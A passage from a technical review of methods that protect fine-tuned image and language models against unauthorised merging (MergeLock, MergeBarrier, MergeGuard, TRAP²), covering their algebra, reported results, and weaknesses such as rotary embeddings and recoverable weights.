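The query becomes (7, 10) and the keys become (−5, 4) and (8, −5), but the scores are still 5 and 6. Averaging these with the original versions gives a query of (4, 6) and keys of (−1, 2.5) and (3, −0.5). The scores are now 11 and 9, which give shares of 88% and 12%, so the head takes most of its information from the wrong position. PaRaMS uses positive scaling factors, so averaging can only strengthen each entry's contribution to a score. When the entries are mixed instead, averaging can also cancel or reverse that contribution.

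### How MergeLock builds its matrices

MergeLock draws new matrices for every head in every layer and builds each one as a product:

$$A = RPD$$

$R$ is a random matrix, $P$ is a permutation and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors. Wang and colleagues say that $R$ makes the result unpredictable, $P$ breaks the correspondence between entries, and $D$ moves the weights further from the base model. They don't test the three parts separately. $P$ may be redundant, because multiplying $R$ by $P$ only reorders the columns of $R$. If the entries of $R$ are independent draws from one distribution, as in the version Jang and colleagues built for their tests, the reordered matrix has the same distribution as $R$.

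A random matrix can also be nearly non-invertible. Its inverse then contains very large numbers, which amplify small rounding errors in the stored weights when the model runs. Jang and colleagues set a minimum for the scaling factors for this reason. In exact arithmetic, the protected model matches the original perfectly, but Wang and colleagues' tables list only accuracy after merging, so it is unclear how closely the two match in practice, for instance with 16-bit weights.

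Wang and colleagues also suggest using the matrices as a secret key. A developer could publish the protected model and give the matrices to authorised users, who would apply the inverses to recover the original weights. Anyone could run the model without the key, but only keyholders could merge it in the ordinary way, which would suit a company that wants to sell merging rights. However, the restored model has no protection, so a single authorised user who leaks the key or the restored weights ends the protection for everybody, and the developer can't withdraw a leaked key.

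### What happens to a merge

Wang and colleagues trained the scene-recognition model mentioned earlier on SUN397, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. MergeLock moved the model's query and key weights an average of 270.3 from the base model, compared with 20.1 for PaRaMS and 0.3 for fine-tuning alone. For the value and output weights, the distances were 114.9 with MergeLock and 9.6 with PaRaMS.

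Wang and colleagues used task arithmetic to merge the SUN397 model with seven others, one at a time. Average accuracy on the two tasks of each pair was 78.1% without protection, 5.9% with PaRaMS and 3.8% with MergeLock. MergeLock's distance was thirteen times as large as PaRaMS's, but it lowered accuracy by only another two percentage points because PaRaMS had already brought the merged models close to guessing. Distance is also a poor measure of protection because a defender could make it as large as they like by multiplying all the queries by a large number, such as 1,000, and dividing all the keys by the same number. Anyone who looked at the weights could spot this change.

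The same pattern held for other protected models and merging methods. Each range below covers the eight choices of protected model, with accuracy in per cent averaged over its seven merges:

| Model and merging method | Unprotected | With MergeLock |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, task arithmetic | 77.7–90.8 | 3.4–10.0 |
| ViT-B/32, TIES | 80.2–92.2 | 2.7–6.9 |
| ViT-B/32, AdaMerging | 76.9–90.4 | 3.3–9.5 |
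| ViT-L/14, task arithmetic | 87.1–94.4 | 2.7–6.4 |
| Flan-T5-base, task arithmetic | 79.0–88.3 | 0.0–0.1 |

Flan-T5 is a small text model, and most of its eight tasks here have only two possible answers. Guessing on those tasks would be right about half the time, so a score of zero means the merged model had probably stopped producing valid answers. MergeLock had this effect even though Wang and colleagues did not protect the attention that connects the part of Flan-T5 that reads the input to the part that writes the answer.

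Changing the merging coefficient did not help the free-rider, as merges with the protected SUN397 model scored around 2 to 5% at every value tested. Wang and colleagues also computed the loss along the straight line between two models, which Wei, Yu and Sakuma had not done for PaRaMS. For four pairs of tasks, the loss stayed low when neither model was protected but rose sharply along almost the whole line when one was. This is direct evidence that the protected model has left the shared basin.

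### MergeBarrier: reversing directions in attention

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed MergeBarrier, a defence for language models that changes both parts of the transformer block. Their paper, *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging*, appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026.

In attention, MergeBarrier multiplies queries and keys by the same orthogonal matrix $S$, which rotates or reflects lists of numbers without changing their lengths. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, so $S$ cancels:

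$$QS\,(KS)^{\top} = QSS^{\top}K^{\top} = QK^{\top}$$

In a layer with several heads, $S$ has a separate block for each head. An orthogonal matrix avoids the rounding problem because its inverse never contains large numbers. MergeBarrier doesn't change the values or output weights.

MergeLock picks its matrices at random, but Li and colleagues look for the $S$ that does the most damage. They consider a merge that averages the protected weights with the original ones, and choose $S$ to push the result as far as possible from the original product of query and key weights:

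$$\max_S\;\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{4}(W_Q S + W_Q)(W_K S + W_K)^{\top} - W_Q W_K^{\top}\right\rVert^2$$

Reversing the sign of every query and key weight would disrupt a merge most, since the weights would then average to zero. But a free-rider could easily recognise reversed signs, so Li and colleagues reverse only the $k$ directions in which the query weights are largest. When the protected model is merged with a nearly identical one, these directions cancel and the others survive, so the merged head computes its scores without the directions that contributed most to them.

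### Replacing the activation with a polynomial

Li and colleagues don't reorder the feed-forward neurons. They rewrite the computation so that the second weight matrix no longer appears in the file in its usual form. The method is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a chosen point by a polynomial. If $z = W_1x$ is the input to the hidden neurons, the layer's output (leaving out the final bias) becomes

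$$W_2\,\sigma(z+b) \;\approx\; \sum_{n=0}^{N}\hat W_n\,(z-z_0)^n, \qquad \hat W_n = W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma^{(n)}(z_0+b)}{n!}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th derivative of the activation, and the powers apply to each neuron separately. The developer runs training examples through the model, records the smallest and largest inputs to the neurons, and sets $z_0$ halfway between them. The released file contains the matrices $\hat W_n$ instead of $W_2$.

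This is no longer exact, because a Taylor polynomial is accurate near $z_0$ but can be far off further away. SiLU, the activation in Llama 2, is approximately $x/2 + x^2/4 - x^4/48$ around zero. At $x = 1$ the polynomial gives 0.729, close to the true value of 0.731. At $x = 5$ it gives −4.27 instead of 4.97, and adding the next term makes it 28.3. More terms would not help at $x = 5$, because the series around zero converges only for inputs between −π and π.

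Protection reduced performance only slightly in Li and colleagues' own tests of three models derived from LLaMA-2-13B. The instruction-following model fell from 45.59 to 45.53 on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. The mathematics model fell from 58.76% to 57.88% on the word problems in GSM8K, and the programming model stayed at 27.80% on the Python tasks in MBPP. The protected models are nearly as good as the originals, but they don't behave identically to them, which PaRaMS and MergeLock require. Each test resembles what the model had learned in fine-tuning, so the scores provide little evidence about unusual inputs that take the neurons outside the range seen in training.

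The expansion also changes the architecture by putting several matrices where Llama 2 has one, so software written for Llama 2 can't run the protected model without special code. In LLaMA-2-13B, the second feed-forward matrices hold about 2.8 billion weights in total, and each further power of the polynomial adds as many again. Li and colleagues expect little or no slowdown because a processor can compute the terms in parallel, but they give no timings. Generating text for one user is usually limited by how fast the hardware can read the weights from memory, so the extra matrices would probably slow it down.

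### MergeBarrier's results on language models

A free-rider can't add these feed-forward layers to those of another model, because the matrices no longer match. Li and colleagues assume that the free-rider puts the base model's original layers in their place and then merges. They tested this with task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, protecting one model at a time and measuring only that model's skill. The table gives scores for three merges by task arithmetic, with the two halves of the defence applied separately and together:

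| Protected model, and model merged with it | Unprotected | Attention only | Feed-forward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, with mathematics (AlpacaEval) | 26.87 | 12.45 | 23.61 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics, with instructions (GSM8K) | 62.17 | 21.20 | 56.12 | 0.00 |
| Programming, with instructions (MBPP) | 35.60 | 11.90 | 30.90 | 0.00 |

Altering the feed-forward layers achieves little by itself. Even when the free-rider discards everything the mathematics model learned in the altered layers, the merged model loses only six points. Mixing the attention weights causes most of the drop in scores, though only the combination brings them to zero. Scores were slightly higher with the other merging methods. The worst case for the defender was a merge of all three models with DARE and TIES, which scored 13.81 on GSM8K when the mathematics model was protected, against 49.05 without protection.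 Li and colleagues also report much higher merged scores for PaRaMS, but in those tests the free-rider first undoes its scrambling, so the results don't show how the two defences compare under ordinary merging.

The combined result holds only if the free-rider cannot recover $W_2$ from the released matrices. Li and colleagues argue that recovering it is computationally infeasible. They liken the task to learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be hard, in which someone must find a secret from equations containing random noise. In their argument, the noise is the part of the activation that the polynomial misses.

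The published equations don't support this argument. The polynomial's error affects the layer's output, but it adds no noise to the matrices in the file. Each $\hat W_n$ is $W_2$ with each column multiplied by a number, $\sigma^{(n)}(z_0+b)/n!$. As the formula is written, a user needs $z_0$ to run the model, so it has to be in the file, and Llama 2 has no biases in its feed-forward layers. A free-rider could therefore calculate each column's multiplier and divide by it. A bias would not hide much either, because comparing two of the matrices shows how their multipliers differ, and that depends only on the bias. Unless the actual release format differs from the equations, a careful free-rider faces only the attention half of the defence, which left the merged mathematics model at 21.20 instead of zero.

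### Rotary positions, shared keys and gated layers

The attention formulas above leave out the position of each token. This makes no difference for the models in Wang and colleagues' tests. CLIP adds position information to the input before the first layer, and T5 adds a number to each score after multiplying queries and keys, so $A$ still cancels in both models.

Llama, Qwen and most other current open-weight language models use rotary position embeddings, the rotations of paired query and key entries that already restrict PaRaMS on Llama 2. They act between the query weights and the key weights, so the score of a query $q$ and a key $k$ depends on the distance $t$ between the two tokens through a rotation $\Theta_t$. With MergeLock's matrices in place, the score becomes

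$$q\,A\,\Theta_t\,A^{-1}k^{\top}$$

This equals the original score, $q\,\Theta_t\,k^{\top}$, for every query and key only if $A\Theta_t = \Theta_t A$. In other words, $A$ must commute with the rotation at every distance. Each pair of entries rotates at its own speed, so $A$ can't mix different pairs. Within a pair, it must have the form

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\-b&a\end{pmatrix}$$

which rotates the pair and scales both entries equally. A reflection is not allowed, because it would reverse the rotation and give a token three positions back the angle that belongs to one three positions ahead. For a head with 128 entries per query, this reduces the defender's choice from 16,384 numbers to 128.

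MergeLock's general matrix $A$ would therefore change the output of a Llama model. A developer would have to restrict $A$ to the form above, though $B$ could still be any invertible matrix because the rotation doesn't touch the values. Wang and colleagues never mention rotary embeddings and leave large language models to future work, and their experiments don't show how well this weakened version protects a model.

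The problem is more puzzling for MergeBarrier, because LLaMA-2-13B uses rotary embeddings. An orthogonal matrix that reverses some directions and keeps others commutes with the rotations only if it reverses whole pairs of entries. The directions in which the query weights are largest will generally cut across the pairs. As published, the method should change the attention scores in every head it alters, yet Li and colleagues report almost unchanged accuracy. Their code presumably respects the restriction, but their equations contain no rotary term and they don't explain how. A restricted $S$ might also do less damage to a merge than the one they describe.

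Grouped-query attention is a smaller obstacle. To save memory, many models let several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 query heads but only 8 key heads. The four query heads in a group must all use the same $A$, because they share the one key that carries its inverse, and the same applies to $B$. This leaves fewer independent matrices but doesn't restrict what each one can be. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this case. Li and colleagues offer a proof for it, but they copy the shared key for each query head and give every copy its own matrix. A released model stores the key only once, so using separate matrices would require storing every copy, which would lose the memory saving. Their experiments don't test this case, because LLaMA-2-13B gives every query head its own key.

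Llama's gated feed-forward layers, which still allow a defender to reorder neurons, compute

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate also allows a continuous change: because $W_{\text{up}}\,x$ doesn't pass through the activation, the defender can multiply any row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by a nonzero number and divide the matching column of $W_{\text{down}}$ by it without changing the layer's output. Mixing neurons would still change the output. MergeLock avoids this problem by leaving these layers unchanged. MergeBarrier's formula has no $W_{\text{up}}\,x$ branch. One could be added by multiplying each power in the polynomial by $W_{\text{up}}\,x$, but Li and colleagues don't say whether they did this.

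### Why an adapter can't carry the protection

All these transformations rely on changing two matrices together, and a developer who publishes only an adapter controls just a part of each. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are now the base weights and $\Delta_Q$ and $\Delta_K$ the adapter's corrections, applying MergeLock to the corrections alone gives

$$(W_Q + \Delta_Q A)(W_K + \Delta_K A^{-\top})^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top} + W_Q A^{-1}\Delta_K^{\top} + \Delta_Q A\,W_K^{\top} + \Delta_Q\Delta_K^{\top}$$

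$A$ cancels in the last term but not in the two before it, where one factor comes from the base model and was never transformed. Those two terms contain most of the effect of fine-tuning, so the transformation scrambles most of it. If a typical base weight is 1 and a typical correction is 0.01, each of those two terms is around 0.01, while the last term is around 0.0001.

The developer could instead add the adapter to the base model, transform the complete weights, and publish the difference from the base model as a new adapter. But that difference also includes the change to the base weights, which is large and doesn't fit into a low-rank correction. In ViT-B/32, an attention matrix has 768 rows and columns, so an exact difference may need a rank of up to 768, compared with 16 for the adapters in the next test.

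Jang and colleagues tried both approaches in their paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. They trained adapters of rank 16 for eight image-classification tasks and measured the accuracy of each adapter used alone, before any merging. Average accuracy in per cent was:

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without an adapter | 42.5 | 60.6 |
| Unprotected adapter | 88.1 | 92.4 |
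| MergeLock applied to the adapter alone | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| MergeLock applied to the full weights, refitted at rank 16 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

With either approach, users would get far better results without the adapter. Jang and colleagues built these adapter versions themselves while promoting a rival defence, but the same failure would be expected from the algebra. With the milder scaling of PaRaMS applied to the adapter alone, ViT-B/32 still classified 87.6% of images correctly, but the scaling had almost no effect on merges.

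MergeLock requires developers to publish a complete set of weights, which rules out a very common form of release.

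## Training a model so that merging breaks it

PaRaMS and MergeLock scramble a finished model with secret permutations and matrices, so anyone who works out the secret can restore the original weights. MergeGuard and TRAP², both published at 2026 conferences, have no such secret. MergeGuard trains the model with an extra penalty and then deletes part of what the model learned. TRAP² trains the model to fail as soon as someone changes the strength of its update, and it works for adapters as well as full weights. Neither method can guarantee the same outputs as ordinary fine-tuning, so researchers can only find out by experiment how much the protection reduces accuracy.

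### How MergeGuard spreads out changes and then deletes some

Chen, Tsai and colleagues describe MergeGuard in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*. They observe that methods such as TIES and DARE set some of each task vector's entries to zero before adding it to the others, which leaves fewer weights that both models have changed. MergeGuard's training stage instead spreads what the model learns over many weights, so that a merge disturbs more of it.

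The tool for this is L2 regularisation, which adds the squares of all the weights to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_{\ell} \lVert \theta^{(\ell)} \rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $\theta^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights of layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. Because the weights are squared, one large weight adds more to the penalty than several small ones with the same total. For example, a weight of 2 adds 4 to the sum, while four weights of 0.5 add 1. The penalty pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their values in the base model, so it can also move the model away from its base.

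Chen and colleagues stress that the penalty applies to each layer separately. But with the same $\alpha$ for every layer, the penalties add up to a single penalty on the whole network, which is a standard way to prevent overfitting. It isn't obvious that such a penalty makes merging harder. In *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, Zhang (2026) found that weight decay, which is similar to this penalty, is one of several training settings that affect whether independently trained models merge well.

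The second stage needs no training. A program disables each layer in turn and measures how much accuracy the model loses. It leaves the most important 10% of layers alone. In the remaining layers it selects the most significant tenth of the weights, or roughly 9% of the whole model, and changes them as follows:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{def}} = \theta'_{\text{def}} - \beta\, M \odot \tau'_{\text{def}}$$

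In this formula, $\theta'_{\text{def}}$ is the model after the first stage and $\tau'_{\text{def}}$ is its task vector. The mask $M$ is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for the others. Chen and colleagues call $\beta$ a small perturbation factor, but they set it to 1 in their experiments, which returns every selected weight to its base-model value. If a selected weight was 0.50 in the base model and training raised it to 0.53, the released file contains 0.50 again.

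The perturbation is therefore a deletion, nearly the reverse of TIES, which drops the smallest changes. A free-rider could probably find the selected weights by checking which ones match the base model exactly, but this would not reveal the deleted values. According to Chen and colleagues, the protected model still works alone because the first stage has spread the same information over many other weights. Merging dilutes those other weights and adds another model's changes to them.

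They support this account with an estimate of the extra loss after merging:

$$\Delta L_{\text{merge}} \approx \lambda_1\lambda_2\,\lVert\tau'_{\text{def}}\rVert\,\lVert\tau_{\text{fr}}\rVert\,(1-\cos\phi)$$

Chen and colleagues write that an angle $\phi$ above 30° between the defender's and the free-rider's task vectors is enough to ruin a merge. But Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors of ordinary models are nearly at right angles, and those models merge well. The 30° estimate therefore predicts failure for merges that succeed, so the experiments are the only real evidence for MergeGuard.

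### What MergeGuard does to image and language models

In the published abstract, Chen and colleagues claim that MergeGuard reduces merged accuracy by up to 90% and costs the protected model less than 1.5%. Their main experiments used ViT-L/14 models fine-tuned on the eight image-classification tasks that Wang and colleagues used for MergeLock. Average accuracy of the merged models in per cent was:

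| Merging method | Unprotected | With MergeGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 79.6 | 30.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 84.5 | 40.3 |
| TIES | 86.0 | 32.6 |
| AdaMerging | 91.0 | 44.2 |

The 90% figure describes the best cases. With AdaMerging, accuracy on traffic signs fell from 97.5% to 2.2%, but with weight averaging, accuracy on cars fell only from 81.6% to 76.6%. The base model averages 65.1% on these tasks and beat the protected merge in 30 of the 32 combinations of task and merging method. So MergeGuard usually leaves the free-rider worse off than before merging, although the merged models still do far better than guessing on most tasks.

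The paper's results don't match its claim about standalone accuracy. Protection lowered average accuracy from 94.1% to 92.4%, a loss of about 1.8 percentage points. The car model lost 4.1 points and the satellite-image model lost 4.4. In the ablation study, three of the protected models have lower standalone scores than in the main results, for example 92.2% instead of 97.3% on aerial photographs. With those lower scores, the average loss is about three points.

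The ablation study also shows that the two stages depend on each other. With task arithmetic, the first stage alone lowered average merged accuracy from 84.5% to 59.9%, the second alone to 73.6%, and both together to 40.3%. For traffic signs and handwritten digits, however, the L2 penalty alone had nearly the full effect, lowering merged accuracy to 12.2% and 13.4% respectively. For scene recognition, either stage alone slightly raised merged accuracy, from 73.9% to around 76%.

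Chen and colleagues tested MergeGuard on the language models Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral, in versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They left the token embeddings, the final normalisation layer and the output layer out of the second stage to keep the models from collapsing. MergeGuard lowered the merged Gemma model's score on the maths benchmark GSM8K from 69.6% to 1.5%, and Mistral's fell from 75.7% to zero with task arithmetic. Merged models kept more of their programming skill. The merged Gemma model still solved 21.3% of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, compared with 64.0% without protection.

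A test with Stable Diffusion is less informative. The merge with the protected model didn't draw a character from the Naruto cartoons, whereas the merge with the unprotected model did. But the free-rider's own model could already draw the character from the same prompts, so the pictures don't show that merging transferred this ability from the defender's model.

MergeGuard takes far longer to apply than PaRaMS, which needed under three minutes for ViT-L/14. For the same model, MergeGuard's search for important layers and weights took between 52 minutes and more than nine hours, depending on the size of the dataset. For the language models, the search took roughly five to eleven hours. These times don't include the training itself.

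### Two attacks by the defenders and an independent test

Chen and colleagues tested MergeGuard against two attacks of their own, Unmask and GradErase. Unmask merges the models and then subtracts the protected model's weights, multiplied by the merging coefficient $\lambda$ (0.3 in their tests). They report that this partly neutralises the defence but also removes essential information about the task. In fact it removes all of it, as the task arithmetic formula shows:

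$$\theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda(\hat\theta_{\text{def}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}) + \lambda\tau_{\text{fr}} - \lambda\hat\theta_{\text{def}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{fr}}$$

The protected model cancels out, leaving the base model's weights at 70% of their normal size plus the free-rider's changes. Unmask averaged 64.6%, close to the base model's 65.1%, as expected of a model that contains nothing from the defender, so a free-rider would have no reason to try it.

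GradErase retrains the merged model. The free-rider uses a small amount of data to estimate the direction $v$ in which MergeGuard moved the weights, and removes that direction from every gradient $g$:

$$g' = g - \frac{\langle g, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

This raised average merged accuracy from 40.3% to 51.8%, which is still below the base model's accuracy. However, the projection blocks movement along $v$ in both directions, so it stops the retraining from reversing the perturbation as well as from reinforcing it. Retraining without the projection would have been a more natural comparison, but Chen and colleagues don't report it.

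Guo, Zheng and colleagues later tested MergeGuard independently in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*. They used the same eight tasks, protected one model at a time, merged by task arithmetic and measured accuracy on the protected task. On ViT-B/32, protection reduced average accuracy after merging from 67.23% to 33.97%. This drop is much smaller than "up to 90%" suggests, but it is probably enough to deter a free-rider, because the merged model scored below the 48.3% that Ilharco and colleagues measured for a CLIP base model without any fine-tuning. Protection also reduced standalone accuracy from 88.81% to 86.31%. Most of that loss came from scene and car recognition, with scene recognition falling from 74.54% to 63.82%.

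On ViT-L/14, Guo and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy from 84.58% to 43.41%, close to the 40.3% that Chen and colleagues had found. Guo and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning, but this agreement suggests that they tested MergeGuard fairly. Their results varied widely by task. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.94% to 17.08%, while accuracy on textures only fell from 65.69% to 64.70%. The base model scores 55.37% on textures, so the free-rider kept nearly all the gain from merging.

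The retest also contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that MergeGuard disrupts image classifiers more than PaRaMS does. In their comparison, merges of PaRaMS-protected models averaged 63.4% accuracy, whereas Guo and colleagues, like the two groups before them, found accuracies near chance. Chen and colleagues probably tested a weaker version of PaRaMS than the other groups. Unless someone tries to undo the scrambling, PaRaMS disrupts merges more than MergeGuard does and leaves the protected model's performance unchanged.

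MergeGuard should have an advantage because it leaves no scrambling to undo. Even so, Guo and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by matching the protected weights to the base model, an attack that the next section describes.

### TRAP²: accurate at only one strength

Jang and colleagues designed TRAP² (Training-time Protection via Task-Robust Adversarial Perturbation) mainly for adapters. Ordinary adapters still work fairly well when a user changes the scale $s$ of their correction to the base weights. TRAP² trains an adapter to be accurate at $s = 1$ and inaccurate at other scales by minimising

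$$J(\Delta W) = \mathcal{L}(W_0 + \Delta W) - \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,w(s)\,\mathcal{L}(W_0 + s\,\Delta W)\,\big], \qquad w(s) = \frac{1}{s}$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is the average loss at other scales, which training increases because of the minus sign. $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts and is unrelated to the merging coefficient $\lambda$ in task arithmetic. In the image experiments, $s$ ranged from 0.05 to 2.0, excluding values between 0.95 and 1.05 to protect normal use.

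Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of training examples and computes the loss with the adapter at full strength.
2. It draws a random $s$ from the permitted range, scales the adapter by it, and computes the loss on the same batch.
3. It multiplies this second loss by $\lambda/s$ and subtracts it from the first.
4. It adjusts the adapter's weights in the direction that lowers the difference. The base weights stay fixed.

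The factor $1/s$ prevents small scales from having too little influence. When an adapter runs at a tenth of its strength, a change to its weights also has only a tenth of the effect. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{\Delta W}\,\mathcal{L}(W_0 + s\,\Delta W) = s\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(W_0 + s\,\Delta W)$$

so dividing by $s$ cancels the factor exactly.

An update can work at full strength and fail at half strength, even though the base model also works without any update. A toy network with two weights shows how. Suppose the network multiplies its input by one weight and then by the other. Both weights are 1 in the base model, and the new task requires multiplying the input by 1.2. Ordinary fine-tuning might add 0.2 to the first weight. At half strength, this update gives 1.1 × 1 = 1.1, halfway between the base model and the goal.

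A protected update could instead add 9 to the first weight and subtract 0.88 from the second. At full strength the network multiplies by 10 × 0.12 = 1.2, as required. At half strength it multiplies by 5.5 × 0.56 = 3.08, which is further from the goal than the base model. The two large changes compensate for each other only at full strength. This resembles the scaling in PaRaMS, but TRAP² lets training find such combinations anywhere in the network. The released version was not made by altering an unprotected one, so an attacker has no original weights to restore.

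### Why averaging changes the scale

Suppose someone averages $N$ models, each consisting of the base weights $W_0$ and an update $\Delta W_i$. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0 + \Delta W_i) = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}\,\Delta W_i$$

Averaging $N$ models keeps the base weights at full strength, because every model contains them, but scales each model's update by $1/N$. That scale is 0.5 for two models and 0.125 for eight. The range used in training goes down to 0.05, so it covers averages of up to 20 models.

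Jang and colleagues tested this part of the reasoning by running single adapters at $1/N$ of their strength without merging them. On all eight image tasks, the protected adapters collapsed as soon as $N$ reached 2, while ordinary adapters stayed largely stable. A developer can run this test before release without knowing which models a free-rider might use.

The TRAP² paper also proves that an update must lose accuracy at a lower scale if its loss is nearly flat at $s = 1$ and curves upwards everywhere between the two scales. The proof covers only part of what TRAP² is supposed to do. At $s = 0$ the loss is that of the base model, regardless of training. A curve that bends upwards all the way from 0 to 1 never rises above the higher of its two ends, so the update would never make the model worse than the base. If the protected update does make it worse, the proof's condition must fail somewhere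 between 0 and 1.

### Merging one protected adapter with seven others

Jang and colleagues ran their main experiments with the same eight tasks and adapter rank as their tests of MergeLock. The tasks match those in the MergeGuard experiments, except that identifying aircraft models replaces scene recognition. Used alone, the protected ViT-B/32 adapters averaged 88.1%, the same as ordinary ones, while the protected ViT-L/14 adapters averaged 93.7%, slightly better than the 92.4% for ordinary ones.

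Jang and colleagues then protected one adapter at a time and merged it with the seven ordinary adapters for the other tasks. Besides task arithmetic and TIES, they used TSV, which splits each update into its main directions and makes the directions of different models perpendicular before adding them. They also used CART, which measures each model's changes from the average of all the models instead of from the base. The table shows average accuracy on all eight tasks in per cent:

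| Model and merging method | Base model | Merge of eight ordinary adapters | Merge with one protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, task arithmetic | 42.5 | 48.3 | 23.1 |
| ViT-B/32, TIES | 42.5 | 48.0 | 36.5 |
| ViT-B/32, CART | 42.5 | 49.6 | 41.3 |
| ViT-B/32, TSV | 42.5 | 51.4 | 24.8 |
| ViT-L/14, task arithmetic | 60.6 | 62.9 | 33.6 |
| ViT-L/14, TSV | 60.6 | 72.4 | 42.0 |
| ConvNeXt, task arithmetic | 54.6 | 49.2 | 14.7 |
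| ConvNeXt, TSV | 54.6 | 65.1 | 14.1 |

ConvNeXt is a convolutional image network without attention layers, so the attention half of PaRaMS and all of MergeLock do not apply to it. TRAP² works on ConvNeXt because it only needs an update that someone can scale. In every row of the table, the merge with a protected adapter did worse than the base model. CART came closest to neutralising the defence on ViT-B/32, but the free-rider still gained nothing.

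With task arithmetic, though, merging gained little or nothing even without the defence. On ViT-B/32, the merge of eight ordinary adapters beat the base model by only 5.8 percentage points, while the adapters used individually beat it by 45.6. On ConvNeXt, the ordinary merge was worse than the base model. A free-rider would probably have abandoned both merges anyway. The results with TSV on ViT-L/14 and ConvNeXt are better evidence, because the ordinary merges gained more than ten points over the base model and the protected adapter eliminated that gain.

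The effect also depended heavily on which task was protected. In the ViT-B/32 task-arithmetic merges, protecting the car adapter lowered the average to 13.4%, but protecting the aircraft adapter lowered it only to 39.5%.

### What happens at coefficient 1

Task arithmetic doesn't require averaging. A free-rider can choose a coefficient of 1, which leaves every update at the strength its developer trained it for. If TRAP² relied only on scaling, the protected skill should survive such a merge.

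Jang and colleagues allowed for this by trying a range of coefficients for each merging method, from 0.1 upwards in steps of 0.1 and always including 1.0, and keeping the one that worked best on validation images. The scores in the table are therefore roughly the best a free-rider could get from a single shared coefficient. None of these scores reached the base model's accuracy, so a coefficient of 1 did not rescue the merges.

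Scaling can't explain this, because the protected update was at its proper strength. The toy network suggests why the seven other updates in the merge matter. Suppose another model's update adds 0.1 to the second weight. With ordinary fine-tuning, the product rises slightly, from 1.2 to 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. With the protected update, it rises to 10 × 0.22 = 2.2, because the enlarged first weight magnifies every change to the second. An update that works only at one exact strength is likely to be sensitive to other disturbances.

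However, the test at coefficient 1 is not quite fair to the free-rider, because adding eight updates at full strength can also ruin a merge of ordinary adapters. It would make more sense to keep the protected adapter at 1 and add the others at, say, 0.2, but a single shared coefficient doesn't allow this. Such a merge might keep much of the protected skill, though it would gain less from the other adapters, much as with PaRaMS at $\lambda = 1$.

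Protection also lowers the merged model's accuracy on the other seven tasks. In the table, the average accuracy of the ViT-B/32 merge by task arithmetic over the eight experiments falls from 48.3% to 23.1%. Reducing accuracy to zero on the protected task alone would have lowered that average by only one eighth, to 42.2%, so most of the loss must have been on tasks with unprotected adapters.

This happens because all the tasks use the same weights. In the toy network, the other model's task needs a product of 1.1. If the free-rider averages the two updates, the first weight becomes 5.5 and the second 0.61, so the product is 3.36. The unprotected update is ordinary, but the protected update has unbalanced the weights they share.

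Jang and colleagues give a lower limit for this damage. If $\Delta W_{\text{fr}}$ is the free-rider's update and sits at a minimum of its own loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fr}}$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fr}}\big(\text{average of the two}\big) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{fr}}\big(\Delta W_{\text{fr}}\big) \;\ge\; \frac{\mu}{8}\,\lVert \Delta W_{\text{def}} - \Delta W_{\text{fr}}\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the average curvature of the free-rider's loss on the way to the midpoint. The formula mirrors the upper limit that Song and Zheng give for ordinary merges, and damage again grows with the square of the distance. The formula doesn't guarantee that $\mu$ is positive, but measurements fit the general idea that damage grows with distance. Across 56 pairs of adapters, the distance between the two correlated at about 0.75 with the increase in loss at their midpoint.

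A free-rider whose merge collapses can leave out the protected adapter and merge the rest, which is what the developer wants. The damage to other tasks mostly affects people who merge many adapters automatically and don't notice which one caused it.

### Full models, text generation and merging with data

For full fine-tuning, Jang and colleagues subtract the base weights from the current weights at every training step and treat the difference as the update. On ViT-B/32, the protected models averaged 87.4% accuracy before merging, compared with 87.6% for ordinary models. Merging eight ordinary models with task arithmetic gave 50.0% accuracy, and protecting one of them lowered this to 28.5%. When the models were merged with TSV, protecting one lowered accuracy from 62.4% to 38.2%.

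Those ordinary models merged surprisingly badly. Guo and colleagues got 67.2% from task arithmetic with eight fully fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models, and seven of the eight tasks were the same. Jang and colleagues used a harder eighth task, but that can explain only a few points of the gap. Their training settings may have produced models that are unusually hard to merge, so the effect of TRAP² on models that merge well is somewhat uncertain.

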